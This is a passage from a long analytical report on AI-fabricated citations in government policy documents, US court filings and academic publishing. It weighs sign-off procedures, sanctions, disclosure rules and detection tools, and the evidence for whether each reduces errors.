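| South Africa, AI policy | Communications department | Minister and Cabinet | Article One and News24 | Two weeks | Whole draft withdrawn, rewrite under way |
| South Africa, immigration white paper | Home Affairs department | Cabinet | News24 | Soon after Cabinet approval | Two officials suspended, proposed measures kept |
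| Newfoundland and Labrador, school plan | A panel with two academic co-chairs | The co-chairs and the province | CBC News | Two weeks | Province promised to correct the citations |
| ENISA, threat reports | ENISA | ENISA | University researchers | Unclear | ENISA acknowledged the errors |
| Australia, welfare compliance | Deloitte | Employment department | Christopher Rudge | Under two months | Corrected version, partial refund |
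| Newfoundland and Labrador, health workforce | Deloitte | Health department | The Independent | About six months | Citations corrected |

In all six cases, someone outside the process found the errors, so a minister's approval or a consultancy's name is weak evidence that anyone has opened the sources. We can't tell from these cases how often internal checks fail, because newspapers don't report the false references that officials catch before publication.

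The outsiders had no special access and mostly did the existence check described earlier. But they had a reason to read closely. McCrindle was preparing to comment on the policy and wanted more time, and Rudge knew the research that Deloitte claimed to be citing. People inside a department who have worked on a document for months mostly want to see it published.

Relying on such readers is risky. They found the errors in South Africa in two weeks because a national AI policy attracts attention. Deloitte's health report went unchallenged for about six months, and a report that few people read could go unchallenged indefinitely. McCrindle also objected that the public would now have to verify every reference itself. That moves the work of checking from one department to everyone who wants to comment.

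### Whether the recommendations can stand

When false references are found in their reports, governments and consultancies usually say that the references were wrong but the recommendations are sound. Deloitte said this about both of its reports. According to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026), Home Affairs said that the measures in its white paper were "not materially affected" and that the false references were in a separate list that the text never cited.

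Deleting the reference list from a white paper leaves readers no way to trace the research behind its measures, if there was any. The deletion doesn't affect the text if no sentence relied on the list. A white paper can state what a government intends to do without citing an academic source, but a claim that a measure will work still needs evidence.

*Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, a Substack post by racheladamsward, gives a more detailed defence. The author had taken part in the consultations on the AI policy, and so had a stake in it but also knew how officials had developed it. The post separates credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, from legitimacy, which comes from the process and mandate behind a policy, and argues that the false references damaged only credibility. It recommends that the department verify the sources and republish the draft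 quickly, because the draft tied AI governance to South Africa's constitution, dealt with inequality and the digital divide, and drew on years of consultation.

This works for some of the proposals. The case for an ethics board can rest on constitutional rights and on what people said in the consultations, so false articles about AI ethics don't weaken it. It doesn't work for the insurance fund, because whether the fund would compensate people fairly and what it would cost are factual questions that consultation can't settle.

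Malatsi argued, less convincingly, that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge (Polity, 2026). But he withdrew the draft about two weeks into a two-month comment period, before most critics needed to respond. McCrindle had already complained that the draft did not deal with global technology companies that dispute South Africa's jurisdiction over them.

A false reference can get into a report in at least three ways. The drafter may have read a real study and used an LLM that garbled its details, so the evidence exists. The drafter may have already believed the claim and asked a chatbot for something to cite, so the evidence may or may not exist. Or the chatbot may have supplied both the claim and the reference, so both could be made up. Readers can't tell which of these happened, even from a corrected reference list, because it looks the same in all three cases.

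Replacing the references can hide the problem. Rudge noticed that in Deloitte's corrected Australian report, several real references sometimes replaced a single false one. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not been based on any particular piece of evidence. Searching for papers that agree with a claim will often turn some up, even if the claim is wrong. A very quick correction is also a warning sign. In May 2025 the White House blamed "formatting issues" for the nonexistent studies cited in a report on children's health, and a revised version appeared within hours, which was hardly enough time to reconsider the claims those citations supported.

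A department that wants to use this defence can test it in four steps.

1. Mark every sentence that cites a false reference, and every recommendation that depends on one of those sentences.
2. Delete the false references without replacing them.
3. Write down what still supports each recommendation. It could be a law, a stated value, a submission from the public or a source that someone has opened.
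4. Where nothing is left, look for evidence on both sides before deciding whether to keep the recommendation.

If the department publishes the results, readers can judge the defence. The test would miss real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for, so somebody still has to compare the other citations with their passages. In the South African case, nobody has publicly confirmed that the other 61 references are genuine.

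### Terms for signing off

Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its Australian fee of about A$440,000. Some accounts put the refund at $290,000, but that is roughly the whole fee in US dollars. A refund gives a consultancy a reason to be careful next time, but it doesn't help anyone who has already relied on the report.

After the Deloitte report in Newfoundland and Labrador, the Canadian government changed its terms for bidders. They must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the government can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Deloitte said it had used AI in the health report only to support a small number of citations. If Deloitte had disclosed this in advance, the province would have known to check the citations. But bidders disclose what they intend to do before the work begins, so the disclosure may not cover a junior consultant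 who uses a chatbot months later.

South Africa's communications department has adopted an internal framework for AI use and is enforcing it, according to ITWeb. The department plans to set rules on disclosure, validation and accountability. Jordan-Dyani also wants ways to verify documents that don't rely on staff admitting to AI use. This is sensible, since the officials in this case had not admitted it. Even an honest person can pass on AI text without realising it, as Edwards did at Ars Technica. Disclosure also doesn't make the content right, as the HELP Committee report on lost jobs showed.

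Seven outside experts, led by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, are also reviewing the policy's positions, evidence and references for the department. They have declared their conflicts of interest and work unpaid. The panel only advises, and the department writes the text, so officials could add a reference after the panel's last review. Using the panel to check references also takes more expert time than necessary, because a careful clerk can establish whether 67 works exist and leave the experts to judge what those works show.

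Neither government appears to have published evidence that its new terms reduce false references. A fair test would compare error rates in random samples of reports from before and after the change. Counting scandals would not work, because the count also depends on how many journalists are looking.

Until there is such evidence, the failures themselves suggest what a sign-off should contain.

- Everyone who signs writes down what they checked, in which version, and what they did not check.
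- One named person who did not write the report opens every cited work and copies the supporting passage beside the claim.
- A contractor delivers those passages and a log of its AI use with the report. The client checks a random sample before paying the last instalment.
- If anyone edits the text with an AI tool after that, the named person compares the new version with the checked one and signs again.

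In South Africa, an honest entry from the minister might have read "policy positions reviewed, references not checked". If the department's entry had said the same, the Cabinet would have seen that nobody had checked the references. Even then, checking ten of them at random would probably have exposed the problem.

A signature can become a formality, as the lawyer's assurance to the court did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, and the named checker can become the person everyone blames. The checker therefore needs paid time and the authority to delay publication. At 15 minutes per reference, the South African list would take about 17 hours to check and cost about $840 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. One per cent of Deloitte's Australian fee would pay for about 58 hours of checking at A$75 an hour.

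These terms cover whether the sources exist and support the claims, but not whether a technical claim about AI is right or still current. When MPs asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." A department needs the panel to check those technical claims.

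## Making lawyers answer for fabricated citations in court filings

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal trial court is responsible for checking its sources, whereas South Africa's Cabinet could assume that someone else had checked. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes existing law supports the legal arguments. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look for errors, and a judge can punish the lawyer who signed. Courts have applied this system to AI-written text since 2023, making it the longest-running test of whether personal liability makes people check such text.

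### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first case to draw wide attention was a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and the answer was yes. When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

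In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel jointly fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions they had cited. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because of what they did after the citations were questioned.

### What Charlotin's database counts

The best-known record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It covers decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and calls this a judgment call.

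Charlotin finds cases for the database himself or receives them from readers, and many entries credit an outside contributor. Occasionally his own reference checker, PelAIkan, finds the errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not determined whether the brief contained hallucinations, but PelAIkan identified at least two. Charlotin markets PelAIkan, so he has some financial interest in the problem he is counting.

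A false citation therefore appears in the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it, and the decision reaches Charlotin. It leaves out errors nobody caught and errors a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented.

The database had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database two days later and counted the US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). There were 4 decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

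In late January 2026, the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database involved 28 people representing themselves, 21 lawyers and a prosecutor. An entry doesn't necessarily mean a punishment, since a warning was the only outcome in 20 of the 50. In 44, the database lists the AI tool as "implied", meaning the court inferred AI use from the errors or hinted at it without identifying a tool.

Legal publishers' records suggest that the database's US total is about right for decisions that discuss the problem. In June 2026, when the database listed 1,058 US cases, UNC Law Library found 889 with a hallucination warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

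### Which lawyers appear in it

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 US cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

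These figures don't show that small firms are more careless. If 90% of the lawyers who file in court work alone or in small firms, they would account for about 90% of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Pfefferkorn says solo practices and small firms dominate the profession but does not compare error rates. Lawyers in small firms do have fewer colleagues to check a brief, but two of the firms had more than 1,000 lawyers each.

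### How penalties changed after *Mata*

Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) summarises 19 US cases up to June 2026 in which courts punished lawyers. Law360 reports two federal rulings from the autumn in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* and *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, and Court News Ohio covers a state ruling from the same season in *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The table lists some of these cases.

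| Date | Case or court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 and letters to the client and judges |
| November 2023 | *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
| July 2025 | *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
| December 2025 | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | Claims dismissed, and $110,204 in penalties and fees (set in March 2026) |
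| February 2026 | *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | $2,500 |
| March 2026 | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus the other side's costs |
| June 2026 | *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court for two lawyers |
| October 2026 | New York federal court | Nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found the errors, after a ruling that ended the case |
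| November 2026 | Delaware federal court | $3,000 for each of two lawyers |
| November 2026 | Ohio Supreme Court | Indefinite suspension, partly for unrelated misconduct |

The heaviest penalties have grown, but the typical fine has not. In Vaquill's October count, 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries had a dollar figure, and the median was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries. Judges disagree about how much these errors matter. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case where the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of bad citations.

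In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and in *Whiting* the Sixth Circuit said much the same about small fines. The Oregon judge in *Couvrette* charged $500 for each of 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of eight authorities with false quotations, a total of $15,500. The other side's legal fees added $94,704.

Penalties now extend beyond the original court. Mike Singh Sethi, one of the lawyers in *Lnu*, told the Ninth Circuit three times that he had not used AI, then said he might have. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, extended his suspension to the immigration courts. In the UK, Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reports that a lawyer was banned for repeatedly failing to verify citations.

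### A false brief in an appeal about carelessness

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) shows how much work a false brief can create. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without properly investigating their client's claims. Heather Hersh, a colleague at the firm, wrote a reply brief in the appeal. Elrod lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in that brief. All the cases on Elrod's list were real, which she describes as increasingly common.

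Hersh first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the summaries on the free legal sites she named and found none of the false quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked directly, and then said it had only helped organise her arguments. Elrod concluded that Hersh had used AI to draft most or all of the brief and had checked none of it. She would probably have paid less if she had been honest from the start.

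Her side had already won the appeal in January, when the court cancelled the $33,000 order for other reasons. The $2,500 penalty was for the brief itself.

### Certifying that authorities exist

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that no generative AI was used to prepare a document or that a person had checked the AI's text. Many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because existing rules required accuracy. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead.

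In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A statement about the authorities is better than one about AI use, because a lawyer can sign it truthfully without knowing which tools a junior colleague used. It also explains the duty in plain words to people who have no lawyer and may never have heard of Rule 11. But someone who files a brief without reading it may also sign the statement without reading it.

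It is also a mistake now to emphasise whether the cited cases exist. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cases were real. The lawyer had written the drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked the result with other AI tools, but did not read the final version. The court said that the responsible lawyer must have "personally read and verified" every citation. It would be better to have lawyers certify this, because they could not truthfully do so after checking only that the cases exist.

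Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. They would have to find each case first, and their opponent could read it without searching for it. But a court would still have to check the attachments, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of fake opinions. When a federal judge asked the Ohio lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, for four suspect cases, she submitted 1,395 pages that contained none of them.

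### A misinformation scholar's declaration

Two of the best-known cases are about AI itself, and both involved expert witnesses. In the first, Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

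Hancock later explained that he had written bullet points and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs. According to Dechert (2024), he had left the marker "[cite]" as a reminder to add a source. Government Technology reports that the tool apparently processed the marker as an instruction and supplied citations. One of them, "Hwang et al., 2023", appeared beside a claim about how quickly deepfakes spread on social media, in a paragraph that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints.

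Hancock knew the field and stood by his claims. He normally used software to check the references in his academic articles, but he did not do so for this document, which he signed under penalty of perjury. He charged $600 an hour for it. The challengers' lawyers found the false citations.

In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused to accept a corrected one. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and that the claims might be right, but wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

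An opponent has a strong motive to find errors but also a motive to quote selectively, so the judge had to check the challengers as well. They had quoted a book by Jevin West, another of the state's experts, to show that he opposed regulating misinformation. She found that they had left out a later passage in the same paragraph, which said that the need for an informed public could justify regulation.

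Courts have since treated other experts the same way. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in Washington State in which the lawyer helped prepare the expert reports and blamed two AI tools for the false citations. The experts apparently had not checked the citations.

### A citation that Claude changed

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics. In April 2025, during a dispute about how large a sample of records it had to hand over, Anthropic filed a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists. A footnote cited a nonexistent article, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, with a link to the journal *The American Statistician*.

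The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, raised this at a hearing in May and asked the judge to question Chen before Anthropic's lawyers could speak to her. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that the judge refused. Anthropic's lawyer Sarang Damle looked up the reference during the hearing and said the study might be real but cited with the wrong authors.

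He was mostly right. Two days after the hearing, his colleague Ivana Dukanovic, of the law firm Latham & Watkins, filed *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), which explained the error. The firm had asked Claude to format a citation to a real article. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude kept the correct link, volume, page numbers and year but supplied a false title and authors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the altered reference and quotes Dukanovic calling it "an honest mistake". The day after the declaration, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers accused Anthropic of playing the error down.

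The error resembles the Self-Refine entry, but here the lawyers could trace it to an AI tool that changed a correct reference during editing. The firm said someone had checked the citations by hand and missed it. Comparing the title and authors with those on the linked page would have exposed the error. The risk extends beyond chatbots. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) notes that the writing assistant Grammarly also appears in Charlotin's database.

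ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic’s Olivia Chen’s declaration* (2025) reports that the judge struck the paragraph and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She seemed sceptical about the manual check. The false reference did not decide the dispute over sample size, however, as she ordered a sample of 5 million, between the publishers' 25 million and Anthropic's 1 million.

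### Whether liability works

When *Mata* was in the news, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Recorded US cases involving lawyers then rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. From January to early October 2026 they ran at a rate of about 466 a year, more than double the 2025 figure. This looks like a failure of deterrence, but the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

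recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false authority × share that someone catches and records

The database can't show whether lawyers' error rate with AI rose or fell from 2024 to 2025, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with it. Recorded cases rose about fifteenfold. Suppose courts and opposing parties became twice as likely to catch and record an error. If AI-assisted filings by lawyers grew tenfold, recorded cases would have risen twentyfold at an unchanged error rate, so the actual increase would mean that the error rate fell by a quarter. If filings only tripled, it would mean that the error rate more than doubled.

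People representing themselves offer a rough comparison with lawyers, because they have no licence to lose and judges often only warn them. Among the January entries, 16 of the 28 self-represented people received only a warning, and three had to pay something. If harsher penalties were making lawyers more careful, the lawyers' share of cases should have fallen. In October 2025, lawyers accounted for 114 of the 274 US cases in Pfefferkorn's two groups, or 42%. Subtracting her figures from Vaquill's gives lawyers about 39% of the cases added over the following year. This small drop is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect, because the two counts define lawyers slightly differently and lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public.

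The usual fine may be too small to deter lawyers from filing unchecked citations. Suppose, for illustration, that a brief cites 20 authorities and reading them all takes five hours, at 15 minutes each. If a fifth of unchecked AI briefs contain a false authority, and someone catches half of those, a $3,000 fine costs the careless lawyer an average of $300 per brief. That is $60 for each hour saved, which is less than many lawyers charge. Adding a suspension that costs $60,000 in lost work would raise the average to $6,300 per brief, so suspension might be a more effective deterrent.

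No penalty can deter someone who doesn't know about the risk. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. This excuse is now harder to believe, and some lawyers have repeated the mistake after a warning. Five lawyers in her sample appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days. Training doesn't guarantee care either. Brinsa notes that the firm in *Leiske v. Kidd* had trained more than 200 employees in its AI policy. Fines also have little effect if they go unpaid. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, Wilson had paid none of a $7,500 penalty imposed five months earlier.

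Even if penalties don't prevent errors, they can make the lawyer at fault pay for the checking. A fine paid to the court doesn't compensate the lawyer who spent hours searching for cases that don't exist, but the nearly $39,000 ordered in New York went to the people who did that work. Other penalties fall on clients, who usually had no part in the mistake, as when the Oregon judge dismissed the claims in *Couvrette*.

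### Data that would settle the question

The before-and-after comparison suggested for government reports would also work here. Researchers could sample briefs from each year, whether or not anyone had challenged them, and check every citation and quotation. If 1% of briefs contained a false authority before a new penalty or rule, and 0.5% did afterwards, a study would need about 4,700 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software could confirm most of the citations, and people could check the rest.

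The researchers would also need a comparison, because AI models and lawyers' habits are changing anyway. If error rates fell in Florida after its certification rule took effect but stayed the same in similar states without one, that would be good evidence that the rule worked. An anonymous survey of lawyers' AI use would help show whether lawyers were being more careful or using AI less.

Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) argues that courts should have to report every AI-related sanction. The reports would fill gaps in Charlotin's list and show whether similar errors receive similar penalties. They wouldn't count false citations that nobody noticed, so they couldn't show whether lawyers had become more careful.

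### Books and reports have no opposing side

An opponent can find errors quickly. The city of Cleveland reported the false cases in Wilson's brief about two weeks after she filed it, while Deloitte's health report in Newfoundland and Labrador went unchallenged for about six months. Court citations can also be easier to check than a book's sources, because lawyers can look up almost any US decision in a shared database, and a book may rely on interviews, websites and out-of-print works. But an opponent doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited hallucinated cases.

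The rule about signatures is easier to apply outside the courts. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, the judge fined two lawyers $1,000 each for signing a colleague's motions without reviewing them. A publisher or government department could likewise penalise anyone who signs off on checks they didn't make. It can withhold payment or decline to publish, though it can't suspend an author from writing.

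A publisher could also pay someone to look for errors as an opposing lawyer would. It could set aside $2,000 of an author's advance, offer an outside checker $100 for each false citation or quotation that it confirms, and give the author whatever is left. A careful author would lose little, and the checker would have a reason to keep looking even if the first few references were sound. The publisher would also have to pay a basic fee, or nobody would agree to check a text that might contain no errors. It would have to judge disputed cases itself, because a checker paid by the error has the same motive to overstate as the lawyers who quoted half of West's paragraph.

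## Rules set by journals, conferences, publishers and forums

A journal, conference or website can refuse to publish a text that contains a false citation, or stop its author from submitting more, but it usually can't fine the author as a judge can fine a lawyer. Between them, these organisations now set five different requirements for AI use, and many combine several.

The table ranks the demands by the strength of the evidence that they reduce errors. Only the first has direct evidence. The other four are ordered by how well researchers have measured the behaviour each is meant to change.

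| Demand on the author | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pass an automated check, confirmed by people | ACL, EMNLP | One conference removed over 100 papers with fabricated citations before publication |
| 2. Disclose AI use | Most leading journals, ICLR | A very large study found no effect on AI use. Nothing on errors |
| 3. Keep AI text out | NeurIPS position papers, Wikipedia | AI use rose in the year one ban began. Nothing on errors |
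| 4. Guarantee accuracy | NeurIPS, ICML, arXiv | Fabricated citations got through under one such rule. No rates from before and after |
| 5. Show the evidence for each claim | Wikipedia | None |

### Checking references before publication

In 2026 the organisers of ACL, one of the language-processing conferences that Sakai and colleagues had audited, ran a final check on papers they had already accepted. Software flagged suspicious citations, and senior members of the programme committee reviewed every flag. ACL reports that more than 100 papers cited works that don't exist. The chairs rejected them all, and their authors can resubmit only through the normal process.

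These papers had got past reviewers, who had already caught many invented references in earlier rounds. The check therefore kept fabricated citations out of print, but nobody knows how many it missed or whether authors will be more careful next year. Sakai and colleagues found fabricated citations in 86 of the 4,510 papers from ACL 2025 (1.9%), including workshop papers. Their figure isn't comparable with the 2026 one because the methods and the sets of papers differ. Applying their method to the papers ACL published in 2026 would give a fair before-and-after comparison.

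The human review was essential. One of the four chairs, David Jurgens, wrote HalRef, a tool that wrongly flagged most of the genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's test. ACL's statement doesn't name the software the chairs used, but rejecting papers solely because a tool like HalRef flagged them would have punished mostly innocent authors.

EMNLP, a sister conference, has gone further. GPTZero, which sells the checking software, says its tool will examine every reference in every submitted paper. Senior committee members will verify any references it flags. EMNLP may reject a paper for a single unverifiable reference and bar all the paper's authors from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027.

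Even an accurate tool would give the committee a lot of work. EMNLP papers had about 42 references each in 2025. If the tool wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 200, about 19% of papers with flawless bibliographies would still get at least one flag. A conference could reduce these false flags by asking authors for the file that generates their reference list instead of relying on the PDF. İlter withdrew his 17% estimate but still recommends that submission systems check references automatically.

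Sakai and colleagues object to immediate penalties because a bad entry may not have originated with the author. They would rather give authors a tool to run before submitting. ACL says authors must confirm every source themselves, whatever produced the entry. The two positions are compatible if a conference offers the tool first and penalises only the bad entries that remain.

### Disclosing AI use

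A disclosure rule is meant to show editors and readers which parts of a text need closer checking. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), He and Bu examined whether such rules affect how much authors use AI. The journal PNAS published the study in February 2026.

He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. The researchers then estimated the share of AI text in 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025, using a statistical method that assesses large groups of papers rather than individual ones. The share rose sharply from 2023, at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

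A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found disclosures of AI use in only 76 (0.1%). The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times as high. Two thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, that is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

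The study doesn't rule out that such policies can work. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare each journal before and after adoption. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers submitted months earlier.

The study's method also measures AI use rather than error. Suppose a researcher in Brazil writes an accurate paper in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it, while a second researcher writes every sentence herself but pastes in three references that a chatbot invented. The method would tend to count the first paper and miss the second. It also can't distinguish polishing from wholesale generation. Nearly all the policies He and Bu analysed allow AI help with writing and editing, so the growth in AI use doesn't break them, but the study shows that authors rarely disclose it.

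One explanation for undisclosed AI use is that honest writers lose trust when they disclose it. He and Bu suggest that authors fear stricter scrutiny or doubts about their originality, and Times Higher Education put this explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, compares silence about AI with hiding a conflict of interest. "I would describe it as a lie", he says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. He also wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because he says nobody can define where it ends.

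Requiring every paper to report on AI use may reduce the stigma, because doing so no longer makes a paper stand out. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every paper and supplies a template, which includes a sentence on how the authors checked the AI's work. But authors only have to report certain uses, such as formulating hypotheses, helping with proofs and translating. The policy only recommends reporting that an LLM found or summarised literature, drafted text or formatted references, which are the uses most likely to produce a false citation. For example, Anthropic's lawyers had asked Claude only to format a citation when it changed the title and authors of a real article.

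### Keeping AI text out

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results and so are the conference papers most like the commentary that outsiders write. In 2026 the track required people to write the papers themselves and limited AI to copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs explained that submitting AI text "externalises the cost of verifying that work", because reviewers can't tell whether the author has checked each line (NeurIPS, 2026). This reason applies equally to books and policy reports.

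The chairs enforced the rule with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It splits a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI text. The paper's score is the share of passages Pangram flags. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that one AI-written sentence could make Pangram flag a long passage, so they switched to passages of about 100 words. This cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

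They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had other warning signs, such as an author with several solo submissions or another rejected paper.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or said nothing about it.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without those signs. Their authors had to prove that they had followed the rule.

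In the third group, the chairs rewarded honesty. They kept a paper that scored 60% under consideration if its author had declared some AI use, but removed it if the author had denied any. This partly answers the complaint that disclosure only hurts people who tell the truth.

The ban did not visibly reduce AI use. In the position-paper track, the share of papers that scored at least 50% with the usual passages rose from 28.5% in 2025, before the ban, to 70.5% in 2026. In the conference's datasets track, which the ban didn't cover, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. AI use was therefore rising anyway, and it might have risen even more in the position-paper track without the ban. The two tracks attract different papers, so comparing them can't show whether the ban slowed the rise.

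PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports a rejected researcher's complaint that the detector is too unreliable for such decisions. The NeurIPS chairs cite audits that put its false-positive rate below 0.1%. They also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored as high as 50%. By the rule of three, that result alone is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.9%. They tested permitted editing on only ten text samples, none of which the detector flagged. ICLR was more cautious for its 2026 conference, using detectors only to decide which papers its area chairs should look at, and acting only if the area chairs found concrete evidence such as an invented reference.

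A more basic problem is that AI-text detectors don't check facts. Badalova and Mayr point out that Pangram can't check whether a reference exists. A detector would pass a paper that a person wrote around a false statistic and fail an accurate paper that an LLM drafted.

People also break bans they have accepted. ICML, another leading AI conference, asks many of its authors to review other submissions. In 2026, some of these reviewers worked under a rule that barred LLMs. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 of them broke the rule after agreeing to it. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

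### Guaranteeing accuracy

Under a guarantee, authors may use any tool but are responsible for the result. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors to ensure that their papers contained "no citations of non-existent material". GPTZero then found such citations in 53 accepted papers. Ansari notes that three to five expert reviewers had read each accepted paper, so the guarantee and peer review both failed to keep these citations out. The guarantee may still have reduced their number, but nobody has applied the same method to earlier NeurIPS papers for comparison.

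Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), hallucinated citations violate the conference's code of conduct, but authors don't have to document AI help with editing. ICML similarly lets authors use LLMs for writing but holds them fully responsible for plagiarism or misconduct, according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*

arXiv attached a specific penalty to the guarantee in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. 404 Media quotes the examples given by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. They include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. Dietterich said that banned authors would afterwards have to get each paper accepted by a reputable journal or conference before posting it. By July the terms sounded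 milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in "a number of cases" and typically ends after three papers.

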